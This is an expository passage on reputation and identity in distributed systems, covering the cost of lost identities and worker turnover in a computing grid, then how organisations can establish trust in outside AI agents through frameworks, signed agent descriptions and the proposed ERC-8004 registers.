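Either solution penalizes an owner who loses an identity by accident. If a disk crash destroys the secret key that proves who a worker is, the worker has to rejoin as a newcomer, just as a cheat does to escape its record. With a fee, the owner has to pay again. With identifiers issued only once, the owner may be shut out unless the authority can replace the key.

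Letting workers leave freely causes further accidental failures. If each worker has a 1% chance of leaving in any hour, for reasons unconnected with the grid, workers will abandon about 5% of five-hour jobs. That is enough to ruin most forecasts made up of fifty jobs, unless other workers take over. These replacements have no record and may not yet understand the protocol, so a system with high turnover has more accidents and less evidence about who causes them.

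### AI agents from different organisations

The same problems arise when a company's AI agent deals with an outside agent. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published a framework for such encounters in August 2026. One of its rules is to treat unknown counterparties as untrusted.

The rule is suitable when an agent cannot tell whether a stranger is dishonest, badly built or working from a different reading of the protocol, because caution limits the damage in all three cases. It also imposes on every honest newcomer the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe. However, a submitter need not reject an untrusted agent. It could start the agent on jobs whose results are easy to verify, or whose failure would do little harm, and let it build a record.

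That record may be less informative for an AI agent than for a machine with a fixed program. An owner can replace the language model behind an agent without changing the agent's name, so a hundred good results from the old model are weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

Identity schemes for agents solve only part of the problem. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025, lets an agent publish a signed description of itself and its abilities. The signature helps others establish who issued the description, but not whether the agent is competent or honest. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, goes further with public registers of agents' identities, feedback about them and checks on their work. However, it warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputations of fake agents.

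Neither scheme limits an owner to one identity, so neither replaces the central authority in Douceur's argument. A signature from a known company still helps, because the company would lose its own reputation if it abandoned a misbehaving agent. An unknown owner has no such reputation to lose, so a system that admits its agent has to rely on dues, deposits or checks of the agent's work.
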